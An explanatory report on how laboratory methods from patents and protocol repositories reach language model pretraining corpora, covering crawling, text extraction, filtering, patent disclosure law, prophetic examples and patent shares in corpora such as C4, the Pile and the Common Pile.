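# Patents and Protocol Repositories as Sources of Laboratory Methods in Language Model Training Data

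## How laboratory methods reach a language model's training data

Large language models learn part of their laboratory biology from text that scientists and inventors wrote to teach a method. This text includes patents, which must explain an invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it, and protocol repositories such as protocols.io and Bio-protocol, where researchers post step-by-step instructions. It also includes methods journals, ordinary research papers and transcripts of laboratory videos. Nearly all of it describes routine work, such as growing cells or copying DNA. A small part covers techniques that could also help someone do harm, so some developers and researchers now filter biology text before they train a model.

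### From the web to a training mixture

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, a unit of text that averages about four bytes in English. The text used in this stage is called the pretraining corpus, and modern corpora contain trillions of tokens. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, describe pretraining as the stage that gives a model the structure of language and a broad base of world knowledge.

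Most of those tokens come from web crawls. A crawler is a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds, and the nonprofit Common Crawl runs the main public one. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that a single two-week crawl collected 2.14 billion pages, or 360 tebibytes of uncompressed content. Corpus builders also use bulk sources, which are collections they download whole from a publisher or an archive instead of getting only the pages a crawler reached. Examples include PubMed Central, the US government's free archive of biomedical papers, and the US patent record.

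Raw web pages need a lot of filtering and deduplication (the removal of copies) before training. The Allen Institute for AI published the recipe for its open model Olmo 3 with counts at each step, which commercial developers seldom do. *Olmo 3* (2025) starts from 252.6 billion crawled documents. Filters for spam, adult content, odd lengths, excess symbols, internal repetition and languages other than English cut these to 38.8 billion, and deduplication leaves 9.7 billion. About one document in 26 remains, but this overstates how much distinct text was lost, because the team pooled 104 crawls that had saved many of the same pages repeatedly. In *CuraWeb* (2026), built from twelve years of Common Crawl, discarding exact copies alone reduced 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. The recipe is now fairly standard, and *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports much the same sequence of extraction, filtering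 and deduplication for a model with 20.7 trillion training tokens.

Builders then combine the remaining text into a mixture, rarely using each source in proportion to its size. For each source, they set the number of repeats, which is how many times training passes through that source in one run. A value below 1 means training uses only part of the source. Kandpal and colleagues, for instance, set repeats to 6 for a collection of open scientific papers, 1 for PubMed Central and 0.25 for US patents.

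Many training runs end with a shorter phase, called annealing, cool-down or midtraining, that uses selected text while the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, falls. Olmo 3's main mixture held 5.93 trillion tokens and its midtraining mixture 100 billion. Its developers preferred to save small sources for midtraining, because even valuable ones may make little difference in the main phase. This preference is relevant to protocol repositories, which are tiny by web standards.

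### Facts, protocols and methods sections

Declarative text states facts, such as that a plasmid is a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry separately from their chromosome. It conveys what *Meta-Cognitive Analysis* (2024) calls "knowing that". Procedural text tells a reader how to do something, such as get the plasmid out of the bacteria, and gives the steps in order, with the materials and settings. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) defines a procedure as a "goal-conditioned sequence of actions".

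Small omissions can ruin a procedure. Chang and colleagues extracted about 351,000 procedures from 980,000 web tutorials and used some of them to test whether models could write instructions without a "critical failure", meaning a fault serious enough to keep the user from the goal. In one example, a model's slow-cooker recipe for glazed nuts has the right ingredients in a sensible order but counts as a failure because it leaves out most of the heat settings, the cooking times and whether the lid should be on. Laboratory procedures have many more settings that could be left out. They also tend to be long, and the team's filter dropped anything over 15 steps as too complex.

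Some evidence suggests that models use declarative and procedural text differently. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) traced which training documents influenced two models' answers. Each factual question depended on a mostly different set of documents. On simple mathematics problems, a document that influenced one answer often had a similar influence on other problems of the same type, and many of the most influential documents demonstrated how to reach a solution. Mathematics problems are very different from laboratory work, however, so this finding may not carry over to laboratory methods. *Meta-Cognitive Analysis* supplied models with either declarative or procedural knowledge alongside a question, and found that declarative knowledge helped more in most tasks.

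Biology procedures are mainly written up in two forms. A protocol gives step-by-step instructions so that another laboratory can carry out a method. A methods section is the part of a research paper that reports how its authors did their experiments. The two differ even for alkaline lysis, a standard way to purify plasmids that is common in teaching laboratories. Alkali and detergent burst the bacteria. An acidic salt solution then makes the chromosomal DNA and protein clump together while the plasmids stay dissolved. A centrifuge spins out the clumps, and alcohol brings the plasmids out of solution.

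Sanchez-Temprano (2025), in *Alkaline Lysis Plasmid Purification*, a protocol on protocols.io, lists the ingredients of each buffer, gives volumes for three sizes of culture, and warns against leaving the cells in lysis buffer for more than five minutes. The probiotics paper *Characterization and In Vitro Probiotic Assessment of Alkalihalobacillus wakoensis* describes a version of the technique in the past tense, giving the volume of the first buffer but mentioning the resuspension, lysis and neutralization buffers without volumes. A genetics paper, *Harmonious genetic combinations rewire regulatory networks and flip gene essentiality*, gives the volumes but identifies the three main buffers by a supplier's catalog numbers, so a reader must look up what is in them. Both papers are written for readers who already know the technique. Protocols can also be inconsistent. Sanchez-Temprano's guidelines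 say always to add RNase A, an enzyme that breaks down RNA, but the materials list marks it as optional.

### One protocol on its way into a corpus

That protocol is a convenient test case because nothing in it is sensitive and its license lets anyone copy it. It went online in September 2025, nine months after the cutoff for Olmo 3's web data, so Olmo 3 cannot have learned from it. It is unknown whether any other model has. But corpus builders' descriptions of their tools show what would happen to such a page.

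A crawler can collect a method's steps only if the page displays them. Sanchez-Temprano's page displays every step. The public page for *Preparation of Plasmid DNA by Alkaline Lysis* (Joly, 1996), a methods-book chapter on the same technique, shows a purchase notice and a list of references. The abstract page for *Preparation of Plasmid DNA by Alkaline Lysis with Sodium Dodecyl Sulfate* (2016), from a standard laboratory manual, gives the expected yield and purity but not the steps. A model trained on these last two pages might learn little more than that the method exists.

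Common Crawl also truncates files above a size limit. A truncated file may not open, and if it does, a protocol in it will be missing its last steps. In March 2025 Common Crawl raised the limit from one mebibyte to five, and two of its engineers, Nagel and Vaughan, reported that the share of truncated PDFs fell from 25.7% to 6.8%.

The next step is text extraction, in which software strips away a page's code, menus and advertisements. On protocols.io, the quantities sit inside interactive labels, and extraction runs the labels into the numbers, as in "Amount250 µL" and "Duration00:04:00". It also drops the step numbers. A person can still follow the result, and a model probably can too.

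The damage is worse in one plain-text version of *Visualizing phosphatidic acid and diacylglycerol at the nuclear envelope in fission yeast* (Foo and Oliferenko, 2025), a methods chapter in PubMed Central that includes a plasmid purification. The sub-steps have lost their letters, but one still reads "Repeat steps h-j again". A reader can work out by counting sentences that these steps are a wash, a spin and the disposal of the liquid, but the recipe for the enzyme mix that comes next, presumably given in a table, is missing. The instruction to prepare the mix ends in a colon, and the next step follows immediately.

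Programs that extract text from web pages can damage or delete tables. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) compared three widely used ones in *Beyond a Single Extractor*. They found that jusText generally deletes tables, trafilatura can lose the contents of cells, and resiliparse keeps the contents but sometimes merges columns. They then trained models on table-heavy pages from each program and tested them with questions about tables. The model trained on resiliparse's output scored 11.9, compared with 3.7 for trafilatura and 1.6 for jusText. The choice of program also changed which pages passed the later filters. Of the pages that passed with at least one program, only 39% passed with more than one. A protocol might therefore appear in one corpus and be missing from another because the two were built with different extraction programs.

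The filters favor ordinary prose. Olmo 3's web rules discard pages with too many symbols or too much repetition. Sanchez-Temprano's protocol, which gives centrifuge settings for three culture sizes at every spin, would probably pass even though it repeats several lines word for word. A bare chart of buffer recipes might not pass, particularly as a PDF, because the Olmo 3 team dropped PDFs that were more than 30% tables or 20% numbers.

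Deduplication may leave more than one copy of a protocol in the training data. protocols.io serves Sanchez-Temprano's protocol as both a web page and a PDF, so a crawler can pick up two near-copies. Kandpal and colleagues treated two documents as duplicates if they shared more than 90% of their 20-grams, or runs of twenty consecutive words. If one copy has "Amount250" where the other has "250", every run that includes that quantity differs. In a protocol full of quantities, that could be most of the runs, so both copies might stay. *Olmo 3* describes separate deduplication steps for web pages and PDFs, which would also let both the web copy and the PDF copy through.

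Deduplication sometimes removes too much. The Olmo 3 team searched for passages of 500 bytes or more that occurred in several places and deleted the repeats, keeping at least one copy of each. This removes page footers, but it could also remove the buffer list from most of a laboratory's protocols if the laboratory pastes the same long list into each. Deduplication does not merge independent accounts of a technique. Addgene, a nonprofit that distributes plasmids, has its own openly readable instructions for alkaline lysis, worded differently from Sanchez-Temprano's protocol, and they would remain even if every copy of that protocol were removed.

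A protocol that reaches this stage can still be left out of the training mixture. Olmo 3's developers sorted web pages into 24 topics and ranked the pages in each topic by quality, using a classifier trained on explanatory answers and chatbot conversations. They included the best pages up to seven times. In their example, they excluded the bottom 40% of a topic. It is unclear how the classifier would score a terse list of commands and volumes, but the score could determine whether a model sees the protocol as many as seven times or not at all.

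### Dual-use biology

Dual-use biology is biological knowledge that has legitimate uses but could also help someone cause harm. The category has no clear boundary. Every branch of biology uses basic techniques like plasmid purification, so filtering them out would make a model worse at ordinary biology with almost no safety benefit. The concern is with a much narrower set of material.

Procedural text gets special attention because of who might use it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which describes removing dual-use biology text from pretraining data, cites developers' worry that models could significantly help people with only basic scientific training. Such people can find facts in a textbook, but they are more likely to lack the order of the steps, the settings, and the warnings that experienced people attach to them, which protocols are written to supply. A detailed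 protocol leaves a novice less to work out than a vague account does, though the novice may still fail, because written instructions can't provide practical skill or a working laboratory.

The importance of patents and protocol repositories to someone filtering a corpus depends on how detailed their instructions are, how easily a corpus builder can collect them, and how much of the corpus they make up. A source can rank high on one of these and low on another. For example, a repository can hold excellent instructions that crawlers seldom reach, while the millions of documents in the US patent record are free to download in bulk, regardless of the quality of their instructions.

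## What a biological patent discloses

A patent lets an inventor stop other people from making, using or selling an invention, usually until 20 years after filing. In exchange, the inventor must publish an explanation of how to make and use it. Patents include laboratory methods because of this requirement, and how courts and examiners interpret it determines how much detail a reader gets.

### The parts of a patent

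A patent on a quicker way to purify plasmids might replace the usual acidic salt solution with a new buffer. The abstract would describe the method and its advantage in a few sentences. In *The Harvard USPTO Patent Dataset*, Suzgun, Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues (2023) found that abstracts in US applications from 2004 to 2018 averaged 132 tokens, too few for usable instructions. The background section, which averaged 627 tokens, covers earlier methods and their drawbacks. In this example, the drafter would probably say there that alkaline lysis is slow, without explaining how to do it.

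The detailed description is the longest part. It averages 11,856 tokens, about nine times as many as the claims, although these figures cover every field and biology may differ. Much of it can be lists of alternatives, such as a dozen possible salts for a buffer or a temperature range of 4°C to 40°C. Drafters include these so that a competitor can't avoid the patent by changing one detail, but they are little help to a reader who needs to choose a specific salt or temperature.

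Most of the useful procedural text is in the examples, which in chemistry and biology often have their own numbered headings within the description. An example in the plasmid patent would read much like a methods section, with a named strain of bacteria, a volume of culture, the speed and length of each spin, and the yield. Freilich (2019), in *Prophetic Patents*, traces the practice of including examples to the growth of organic chemistry in the early twentieth century. Unlike a drawing of a machine, which is often enough for an engineer to build it, a drawing of a molecule may not show a chemist how to make it.

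The claims, which define what the inventor owns, can also look like procedures. A method claim lists steps, such as bursting the cells, adding the buffer and collecting the liquid, but it usually gives few settings because every added detail narrows what the claim covers.

Many biotechnology patents also have a sequence listing, a computer-readable list of DNA, RNA or protein sequences. It identifies molecules but doesn't explain how to make or use them. Drawings sometimes explain this, for instance in a flow chart, but the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) leaves them out of *Patent Grant Full Text*, its weekly text release.

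### Written description, enablement and best mode

The patent statute, at 35 U.S.C. 112(a), sets three disclosure duties. First, the written description must show that the inventor had "possession" of the invention at the time of filing. Freilich explains that the inventor need not have built anything, since a clear enough description on paper will do. Second, under the enablement requirement, the text must use "full, clear, concise, and exact terms" that enable a person skilled in the field to make and use the invention, according to the statute as reproduced by USPTO. Third, the inventor must disclose the best mode, which is the way of carrying out the invention that he or she considers best.

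The best mode duty could be the most valuable to someone trying to repeat a method, because it covers the tips that separate good results from poor ones. If the plasmid inventor knew that the buffer worked far better ice-cold, the patent would have to include that fact. USPTO's *The Best Mode Requirement* describes a case where a laser's inventors broke the rule by leaving out details of how they preferred to join its parts. Readers could not have found those details in the literature, and published advice contradicted them.

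Since September 2011, however, courts have had no power to invalidate a patent for failing to disclose the best mode. Examiners can still object, but they assume that the applicant has complied unless they have evidence otherwise. They rarely have such evidence, so they rarely enforce the duty.

### How much experimentation is too much

The enablement requirement has more force. USPTO's *The Enablement Requirement*, part of the manual that examiners follow, traces the test to a 1916 Supreme Court decision. A skilled person must be able to practice the invention without "undue" or unreasonable experimentation. Some trial and error, even if complicated, is acceptable when people in the field routinely do that kind of work. The inventor can describe just one way of making and using the invention, provided that it bears a reasonable relation to everything the claim covers, and the result doesn't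 have to be good enough to sell.

Examiners and courts decide whether experimentation is undue by weighing eight factors from *In re Wands*, a 1988 appeals court decision. Three concern the field: what people already knew, how skilled its ordinary practitioners are, and how predictable its results are. Two more are the nature of the invention and the breadth of the claims. The others are how much direction the inventor gives, whether there are working examples, and how much experimentation the reader would still have to do.

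*Wands* concerned a diagnostic test that used antibodies. The court reversed the patent office's rejection of the claims. The application gave considerable direction, workers in the field were highly skilled, and all the necessary methods were well known. The inventors therefore won partly because of what readers knew or could find elsewhere.

According to the USPTO, an applicant must give more guidance when a field is new or its results are hard to predict, as they are in biology. The earliest patents on a technique might therefore explain it more fully than later ones. Examiners judge each application by what the field knew on the filing date, so the same description could have been inadequate in an application filed in 1990 but adequate in one filed in 1996.

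Examiners do use these rules in biology. IPWatchdog's *§ 112 Rejections* (2017), an analysis on a patent news site, found that the examining division for biochemistry and organic chemistry stood out for rejections under Section 112. That section also covers unclear claims, so not all of these rejections were for inadequate teaching.

### Amgen v. Sanofi

In 2023 the Supreme Court applied the enablement test to antibodies that lower LDL cholesterol. The antibodies attach to a protein called PCSK9 and block it from binding to cholesterol receptors. Amgen's patents identified 26 antibodies by their amino acid sequences but claimed every antibody that bound to particular places on PCSK9 and blocked it. Evidence in the lower court suggested that there were millions of candidates, and a scientist would have to test each one to find out whether it worked.

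Amgen argued that its patents taught scientists how to find the rest. The patents described a "roadmap", which was to make a wide range of antibodies and screen them. They also described conservative substitution, which means replacing amino acids in a known antibody with similar ones and testing the result. Serebrov (2023) reported in *SCOTUS* that the court called these "little more than two research assignments". SCOTUSblog's *Amgen Inc. v. Sanofi* records a 9–0 vote against Amgen. The court explained that a few examples can still support a broad claim if the patent identifies a quality, shared by the whole class, that makes its members suitable for the purpose.

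The decision was about the breadth of the claims. In the passage quoted in Ballotpedia's *Amgen Inc. v. Sanofi*, the court accepted that the patents enabled the 26 antibodies, which even Sanofi conceded. A drafter can therefore comply with the ruling by narrowing the claims, without improving the explanation. The USPTO manual still uses the *Wands* factors and treats the court's "reasonable" experimentation as the same standard.

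A patent's text stays in the public record even if a claim is invalidated. Amgen's instructions for making and screening antibodies are still there, and a language model could learn from them as easily as from those in a valid patent.

### What patents leave to the reader

A patent can leave out whatever people in the field already know, and the USPTO says it "preferably omits" such material. Legally, the text only has to be sufficient for a skilled reader, who can supply common techniques or look them up. The plasmid patent might therefore state only that the inventor burst the cells "by standard methods", and begin its detailed instructions at the new buffer. A drafter can also omit a drug's dose if a specialist could work it out without undue experimentation.

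An experienced molecular biologist would lose little from these omissions, but a beginner with only the patent might be unable to start. A language model's training data probably includes many other descriptions of the standard step, though the model may not be able to combine them correctly.

A written description is sometimes not enough for even an expert to reproduce a biological invention. Suppose an inventor finds an unusual baker's yeast after screening thousands of samples from orchards. Another scientist could repeat the search exactly and never find the same yeast. US rules let the inventor deposit a living sample with a recognized culture collection and cite its accession number in the patent. Other people can request the sample after the patent office grants the patent. The deposit can satisfy the enablement duty, but the text then contains an accession number where a reader might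 have expected instructions, and a model trained on that text has no access to the yeast itself.

Inventors don't have to deposit every living thing they modify. The USPTO cites a 1991 case about the best mode duty in which the inventors had inserted genetic material into a cell obtained from generally available sources. The court held that an adequate description was enough, and that it did not matter whether another scientist could duplicate the cell exactly.

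### Working and prophetic examples

Some experiments described in patents were never carried out. Patents can include working examples, which report experiments that were performed, and prophetic examples, which describe experiments whose results the inventor has only predicted. US law permits both, and a prophetic example can help satisfy the enablement requirement.

Often only the verb tense distinguishes a working example from a prophetic one. In the plasmid patent, "the cells were lysed for four minutes, and the yield was 12 micrograms" would be a working example, and the same sentence in the present tense would be prophetic. An inventor who writes a prediction in the past tense risks making the whole patent unenforceable.

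The patent office adopted this convention in 1981. According to Freilich, its original rule also required applicants to indicate which experiments were only predictions, and prohibited results in prophetic examples. Nine months later the office withdrew most of the rule but kept the part about tense.

Freilich used the convention to count prophetic examples. She collected the chemistry and biology patents the office issued from January 1976 to May 2017, along with applications from 2001 onward, 2.2 million documents in all. An algorithm split their example sections into 12.3 million examples and sorted them by tense. In the granted patents, 17% of examples were prophetic, which left about 5 million working examples. Of the patents with an examples section, 24% had both kinds and 6% had only prophetic ones.

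A patent agent checked 100 of the examples by hand and found nine errors. In six of them, the algorithm had counted a prophetic example as working, so 17% may be slightly too low. The sample also includes plastics and other industrial chemistry, so the figure is not specific to biotechnology. Only about half of the patents had a separate examples section that the algorithm could process.

Many prophetic examples contain the same kind of procedural text as real ones. Of the 1,000 that Freilich classified, 42% had no results and typically consisted of a procedure or a list of ingredients. Another 41% gave detailed results, generally with numbers, and the remaining 17% described an outcome in general terms. About 91% concerned in vitro work rather than experiments on cells, animals or people.

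Some of these procedures would presumably work, particularly those that are small variations on experiments the inventor had already done. Freilich argues that many are inaccurate, but her evidence is indirect. Results in chemistry and biology are hard to predict, and owners are more likely to abandon patents with more prophetic examples. She acknowledges that owners could abandon them for other reasons. Carrying out a random sample of prophetic examples in a laboratory would be a much better test.

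Readers may also overlook the tense. Freilich chose 100 patents that contained only prophetic examples and looked at one publication citing each. In 99 cases, the publication did not make clear that the work was hypothetical. This doesn't show that all 99 publications relied on invented data. One citation she quotes, for example, only mentions known ways to make a type of compound.

Freilich and Ouellette (2019), in *Science Fiction*, asked 26 patent drafters about prophetic examples. Drafters who used them said that inventors often lacked the time or money to test an idea before they wanted to file. For example, an inventor who has made one protein may expect it to work with a few amino acids changed, and a prophetic example can extend the patent to those versions. The drafters agreed that explicitly labeling an example as prophetic would not weaken the patent. Patent offices in Europe,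 Canada, Japan and China are more skeptical of prophetic examples, but inventors often file the same text in several countries, and translation can erase the tense that marks an example as prophetic.

A language model could easily make the same mistake as the scientists. Textbooks and recipes describe reliable procedures in the present tense, so a model couldn't tell from the grammar alone that a passage is a guess.

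### Whether scientists learn from patents

Ouellette (2011), in *Do Patents Disclose Useful Information?*, argued that patents contain technical information that isn't available elsewhere. In her survey of 211 nanotechnology researchers, which she summarized for IPWatchdog (2013), 64% had read patents. Among those who read them for scientific reasons, 60% found useful technical information. Legal scholars used to assume that scientists ignored patents, either because the documents were unreadable or because reading them could increase a researcher's liability for infringement. Only three of the researchers surveyed seemed to avoid patents for fear of liability.

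Only 38% of patent readers, however, thought the patents they had read were reproducible. Ouellette and some former colleagues also examined nanotechnology patents and found useful information that did not duplicate the scientific literature, but they judged that many of the patents lacked details needed to reproduce the invention.

Some respondents were more enthusiastic. One had found sample-preparation recipes that did not appear in other publications. Another trusted patents more than papers, believing that academics deliberately remove essential steps. In a 1994 survey of research managers at manufacturing firms, which Ouellette also discusses, about 50% of US respondents rated patents as moderately or very important to a recent project, compared with 62% for scientific publications.

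The share of researchers who find patents useful could be higher in biology than in nanotechnology, because researchers in biotechnology and chemistry use patents for technical information more than those in other fields do. But these surveys measure opinions. The 38% figure reflects how confident readers felt, and nobody asked them to follow the instructions in a laboratory.

### Publication and secrecy orders

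Much patent text becomes public before an examiner decides whether it explains the invention well enough to pass the enablement test. Until 2001, the patent office kept applications secret unless it granted a patent. As Suzgun and colleagues explain, it now publishes most of them 18 months after the earliest filing date. If an examiner later rejects an application, its published text remains available, so the public record contains some instructions that failed the enablement test.

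Secrecy orders prevent the publication of a few applications. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office lets defense agencies inspect applications that might affect national security. If an agency concludes that disclosure would be harmful, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and does not publish the application or grant the patent while the order is in force. In peacetime an order lasts for up to a year, but the government can renew it repeatedly.

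A secrecy order keeps a patent application from being published, so the application can't enter a training corpus through the patent record. The orders serve national security across all technologies, and the applications stay hidden, so outsiders can't judge how thoroughly the orders cover dual-use biology.

### Teaching by law or disclosing the minimum

Drafters have good reason to explain an invention properly. A claim that goes beyond what the patent teaches can fail, as Amgen's did, and an applicant can't fix an inadequate description by adding new material after filing. Applicants who want broad protection in an unpredictable field like biology therefore have a strong incentive to include many examples.

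Critics doubt that patent disclosures are much use to scientists. Chien's *Contextualizing Patent Disclosure* describes the average patent as vague and full of legalese. The legal scholar Seymore points out that inventors don't have to understand how or why an invention works, so a patent can meet the legal minimum and still be technically uninformative. Companies also have a motive to keep their best manufacturing knowledge from competitors, and the best mode rule no longer does much to stop them.

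Weak enforcement supports the critics. In *Examining Patent Disclosures*, Ouellette and Reinecke (2026) found that examiners and courts concentrate on whether an invention is new. When they do question the disclosure, they usually object that part of a claim has no support at all. Scientific peer reviewers also ask whether the support is sound, and regularly find faulty methods or data analysis. Freilich found a similar gap in the examination files of 100 patents that had only prophetic examples. The patent office had rejected all 100 at some point for lack of enablement or usefulness, but no file contained any discussion of the prophetic examples.

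AI drafting tools could add more unreliable text. Stanford Law School's *Patent Disclosures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes a test in which three tools, including ChatGPT-4o, now an old model, wrote patent descriptions of four technologies in fluid dynamics. The tools generally described the two existing technologies in enough detail for a skilled researcher to replicate them, with some errors. They also produced plausible descriptions of two hypothetical technologies, but these would not have worked. Many of the descriptions were still good enough to satisfy an examiner. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but examiners would still have difficulty catching those that remain.

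The critics have a stronger case that patents are unreliable than that they disclose too little. Reporting an experiment may be the easiest way to support a biological claim, even for a drafter who wants to disclose as little as possible, and the 5 million working examples in Freilich's sample suggest that drafters do this very often. Those examples may omit routine steps that a protocol would include, and the patent office can grant a patent without anyone outside the inventor's laboratory having repeated the experiments.

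## Patent text in pretraining corpora

Some builders of pretraining corpora download patents in bulk, from the patent office or from a service that repackages its records. Others get them from web crawls that include sites such as Google Patents. Bulk downloads supply far more patents, but some builders who use them keep only part of each document and leave out the examples, which contain most of the laboratory methods.

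### Bulk files

The USPTO releases the text of newly granted patents every Tuesday, and its files go back to January 1976. Its *Patent Application Full Text* collection starts in March 2001 and adds published applications every Thursday. The files are now in XML, which labels each part of a document, so a program can easily extract one section or keep them all.

Many corpus builders use a repackaged version instead. PatentsView distributes the office's records as tables. Google Patents Public Data, which Google produces with IFI CLAIMS, goes back much further. Kandpal and colleagues report that its US documents start in 1782. That date is probably wrong, because Congress passed the first US patent law in 1790, but the collection clearly includes old patents scanned from paper. Their text is less reliable because the software that reads scans misspells and misses words.

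Copyright is rarely an obstacle to using patent text. Kandpal and colleagues treat US patents as public-domain government works, so they could include them in a corpus limited to openly licensed text. The repackaged versions carry a Creative Commons license that allows reuse with attribution. *A Large-Scale Dataset for Cross-Lingual Multi-Jurisdiction Patent Drafting* (2026) lists this license for Google's collection, and *SciTBERT* (Gebhart and Funk, 2026) lists it for PatentsView. Foreign patents can be harder to reuse. The patent-drafting dataset also includes Japanese text, which its developers obtained from another research team with permission to redistribute. They bar commercial use of the combined dataset.

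### Patents in web crawls

A Google Patents page normally shows a patent's full text, including the examples. A crawler that saves the page therefore collects the examples and the methods in them, whether or not the corpus builder wanted patents.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports how many tokens each website contributed to the main English version of C4, a corpus that Google researchers made from the April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot and used to train the T5 model. Google Patents contributed the most, ahead of Wikipedia and every news site, and another patent site was in the top ten.

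Google's patent site is the largest website in C4, but it supplies only a small part of the corpus. The audit's table of patent offices lists a total of about 90,700 patents from the site, out of 365 million documents in C4. If these patents were about as long as the US applications that Suzgun and colleagues measured, they would contain roughly 1.2 billion tokens, less than 1% of C4's 156 billion. Web crawling also missed most of the patent record, since the bulk files contain millions of documents.

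About 78% of the patents in C4 came from the US office. More than 10% came from offices that require a language other than English, mainly those of Japan, China and South Korea. Google machine-translates foreign patents into English, so these patents could be machine translations, though some may not be, because some offices also accept translations from the applicant. For some older foreign patents, software extracted the text from a scan before translating it, so errors could enter at either step. Such errors matter more in a method than in a general description, because a missing decimal point in a volume could ruin the method.

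C4's filters would have damaged some patents further. They deleted every line that had fewer than three words or did not end in a punctuation mark, which would remove many headings and table rows. They also discarded any page containing a word from a list of offensive terms. When Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the discarded pages by topic, they found pornography and hate speech but also groups of pages on medicine and infant care, so this filter may have discarded some biomedical patents too.

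These figures describe a single crawl from 2019. Newer corpora combine many more crawls and filter them differently, so patents could now make up a larger or smaller share. Developers' published lists of sources are little help because they can leave out patents collected through web crawls. *TxT360* (Tang, Ranjan and colleagues, 2024) compares eight corpora and marks only two, its own and the Pile, as having a US patent source. It marks C4 as having none, even though Google Patents was the largest website in C4.

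### Which parts of a patent each corpus keeps

The research group EleutherAI released the Pile, an influential early corpus of 22 sources, at the end of 2020. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Pile* that they took only the background sections of granted US patents because these contain a lot of technical writing aimed at a non-technical audience. The sections came to 22.9 GiB and averaged 4.08 KiB each, which implies about 5.9 million patents. A full training run used them twice, so they made up 3.65% of the training text. EleutherAI's script for collecting them, *pile_uspto*, is public.

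This choice left out the examples, which contain nearly all the laboratory methods. Some complete patents could still have entered the Pile through its large web component.

TxT360 includes 45 GB of US patent text, with a cutoff in the third quarter of 2024. Its dataset card doesn't state which sections this text comes from, but Tang and colleagues count 4.95 billion tokens in it. At four bytes per token, the Pile's background sections would come to about 6 billion tokens, and the complete patents in Kandpal and colleagues' Common Pile would come to about 165 billion. TxT360 therefore almost certainly has excerpts rather than complete patents, and they may well be background sections too.

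Newer patent corpora also vary in which parts of patents they include. *Patent Language Model Pretraining with ModernBERT* (Yousefiramandi and Cooney, 2025) describes a corpus covering more than 60 million patents, built at Clarivate, a company that sells patent information. It contains abstracts, the first independent claim of each patent, and plainer summaries written by Clarivate's experts, but no worked examples.

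Gebhart and Funk's October 2026 corpus includes much more of each document. They took the claims, summaries, detailed descriptions and figure descriptions of US applications from an April 2026 copy of PatentsView's files. They estimate this text at 18.6 billion tokens, which seems too low. *Patent Representation Learning via Self-supervision* (2025) uses 2.78 million US applications filed from 2010 to 2018, or about 309,000 a year. At that rate, the text Gebhart and Funk count for 2014 to 2018 averages only about 2,100 tokens per application, while the detailed description alone averages nearly 12,000. Either their corpus is missing some of the text or they undercounted it.

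Both of these corpora were for training encoders, which convert documents into numbers for searching and sorting and don't write answers. Among the general-purpose corpora discussed here, only the Common Pile includes complete patents in bulk.

| Corpus | Described by | Patent text it includes | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | Dodge and colleagues | Text of crawled patent pages | About 90,700 patents from Google's site |
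| The Pile | Gao and colleagues | Background sections of grants | 22.9 GiB |
| TxT360 | Tang and colleagues | Probably excerpts | 4.95 billion tokens |
| Common Pile | Kandpal and colleagues | Complete grants and applications | 661 GB after filtering |
| Clarivate's corpus | Yousefiramandi and Cooney | Abstracts, first claims and expert summaries | 31.6 billion tokens after filtering |
| SciTBERT's corpus | Gebhart and Funk | Most sections of applications | 18.6 billion tokens |

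### Patents in the Common Pile

The raw collection assembled by Kandpal and colleagues included 20.3 million patent documents. These held 1,003 GB of text, more than any other source except computer code. After filtering, 17.0 million patent documents and 661 GB remained. Filtering removed a much larger share of the code, so patents became the largest source, with 36% of the remaining text.

For patents, the filters removed very short documents and those with too many improbable words, a sign of a bad scan. The team then removed near-duplicates across the whole corpus. The patents they removed averaged about 105 KB, compared with 39 KB for those they kept, a difference that the rule about short documents can't explain.

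One possible explanation is that the filter for bad scans also removed some biological patents by accident. It compared each document's words with their frequency in ordinary English, so a patent full of DNA sequences or long chemical names could fail just as a garbled scan would. This is speculative because Kandpal and colleagues don't break down the losses by field.

The team then reduced the patents' weight to 0.25 repeats, so training used the equivalent of about 4.3 million complete patents, or 41.3 billion tokens. That was 4.1% of the trillion-token mixture for their model Comma. They trained a second version of Comma on the same mixture twice, for a total of about 83 billion patent tokens.

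By comparison, the corpus had 183 GB of open scientific papers from the peS2o collection, little more than a quarter as much text as the patents. But the team repeated those papers six times in training, so they supplied 274 billion tokens. PubMed Central, the main archive of biomedical papers, was used once and supplied 36.8 billion. Comma was therefore trained on slightly more text from patents than from PubMed Central, even after the reduction.

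Comma's team left patents out of the cool-down, the final training phase, which used about 38 billion tokens of text that the team considered high quality. They also left out PubMed Central, but included textbooks, encyclopedias, cooking recipes and some peS2o papers.

### Why the developers reduced patents' weight

Kandpal and colleagues expected large quantities of patent text to be poor training data because patents differ so much from ordinary language in their wording, terminology and repetition. A typical claim, for example, is a single long sentence that repeats phrases from earlier claims.

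For each source that was large enough, the team also trained a separate small model, with 1.7 billion parameters, on 28 billion tokens from that source alone. They then tested the models on common-sense reasoning and general knowledge. The amount of text in a source poorly predicted its model's scores. The team gave more weight to sources whose models scored well and less to those whose models scored badly, repeating no source more than six times. They assumed that sources too small to test were good and repeated those six times as well. They set the weights by judgment, after finding that an automatic method did no better.

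This is a sensible way to build a general-purpose model, but it provides little evidence about the value of patents for laboratory biology. The tests included everyday physical reasoning, social situations and exam questions, but none measured whether a model could explain how to purify a plasmid. Training on a source could lead to poor scores on all of them even if the source contained many usable methods.

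The share of patent text in a training mixture depends on the developer's goals, so Comma's 4.1% may not be typical. Gebhart and Funk wanted a model that could relate patents to scientific papers, and they gave patents 35.3% of their mixture. A company training a model for chemists or drug developers might also want more patent text than Comma had.

### How much of the patent record is biology

Most patents have nothing to do with biology, and those that do are hard to count. Patent offices label each patent with codes from the Cooperative Patent Classification, but its categories don't match laboratory biology very well. Class A61, for medical and veterinary science and hygiene, is among the most common classes in granted patents, according to *PATENTWRITER* (2025), a study of AI patent drafting. It covers drugs, but also surgical instruments, artificial joints and cosmetics. Class C12 covers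 biochemistry and genetic engineering along with beer and wine. Many patents have several codes, so adding up class totals would count some patents more than once.

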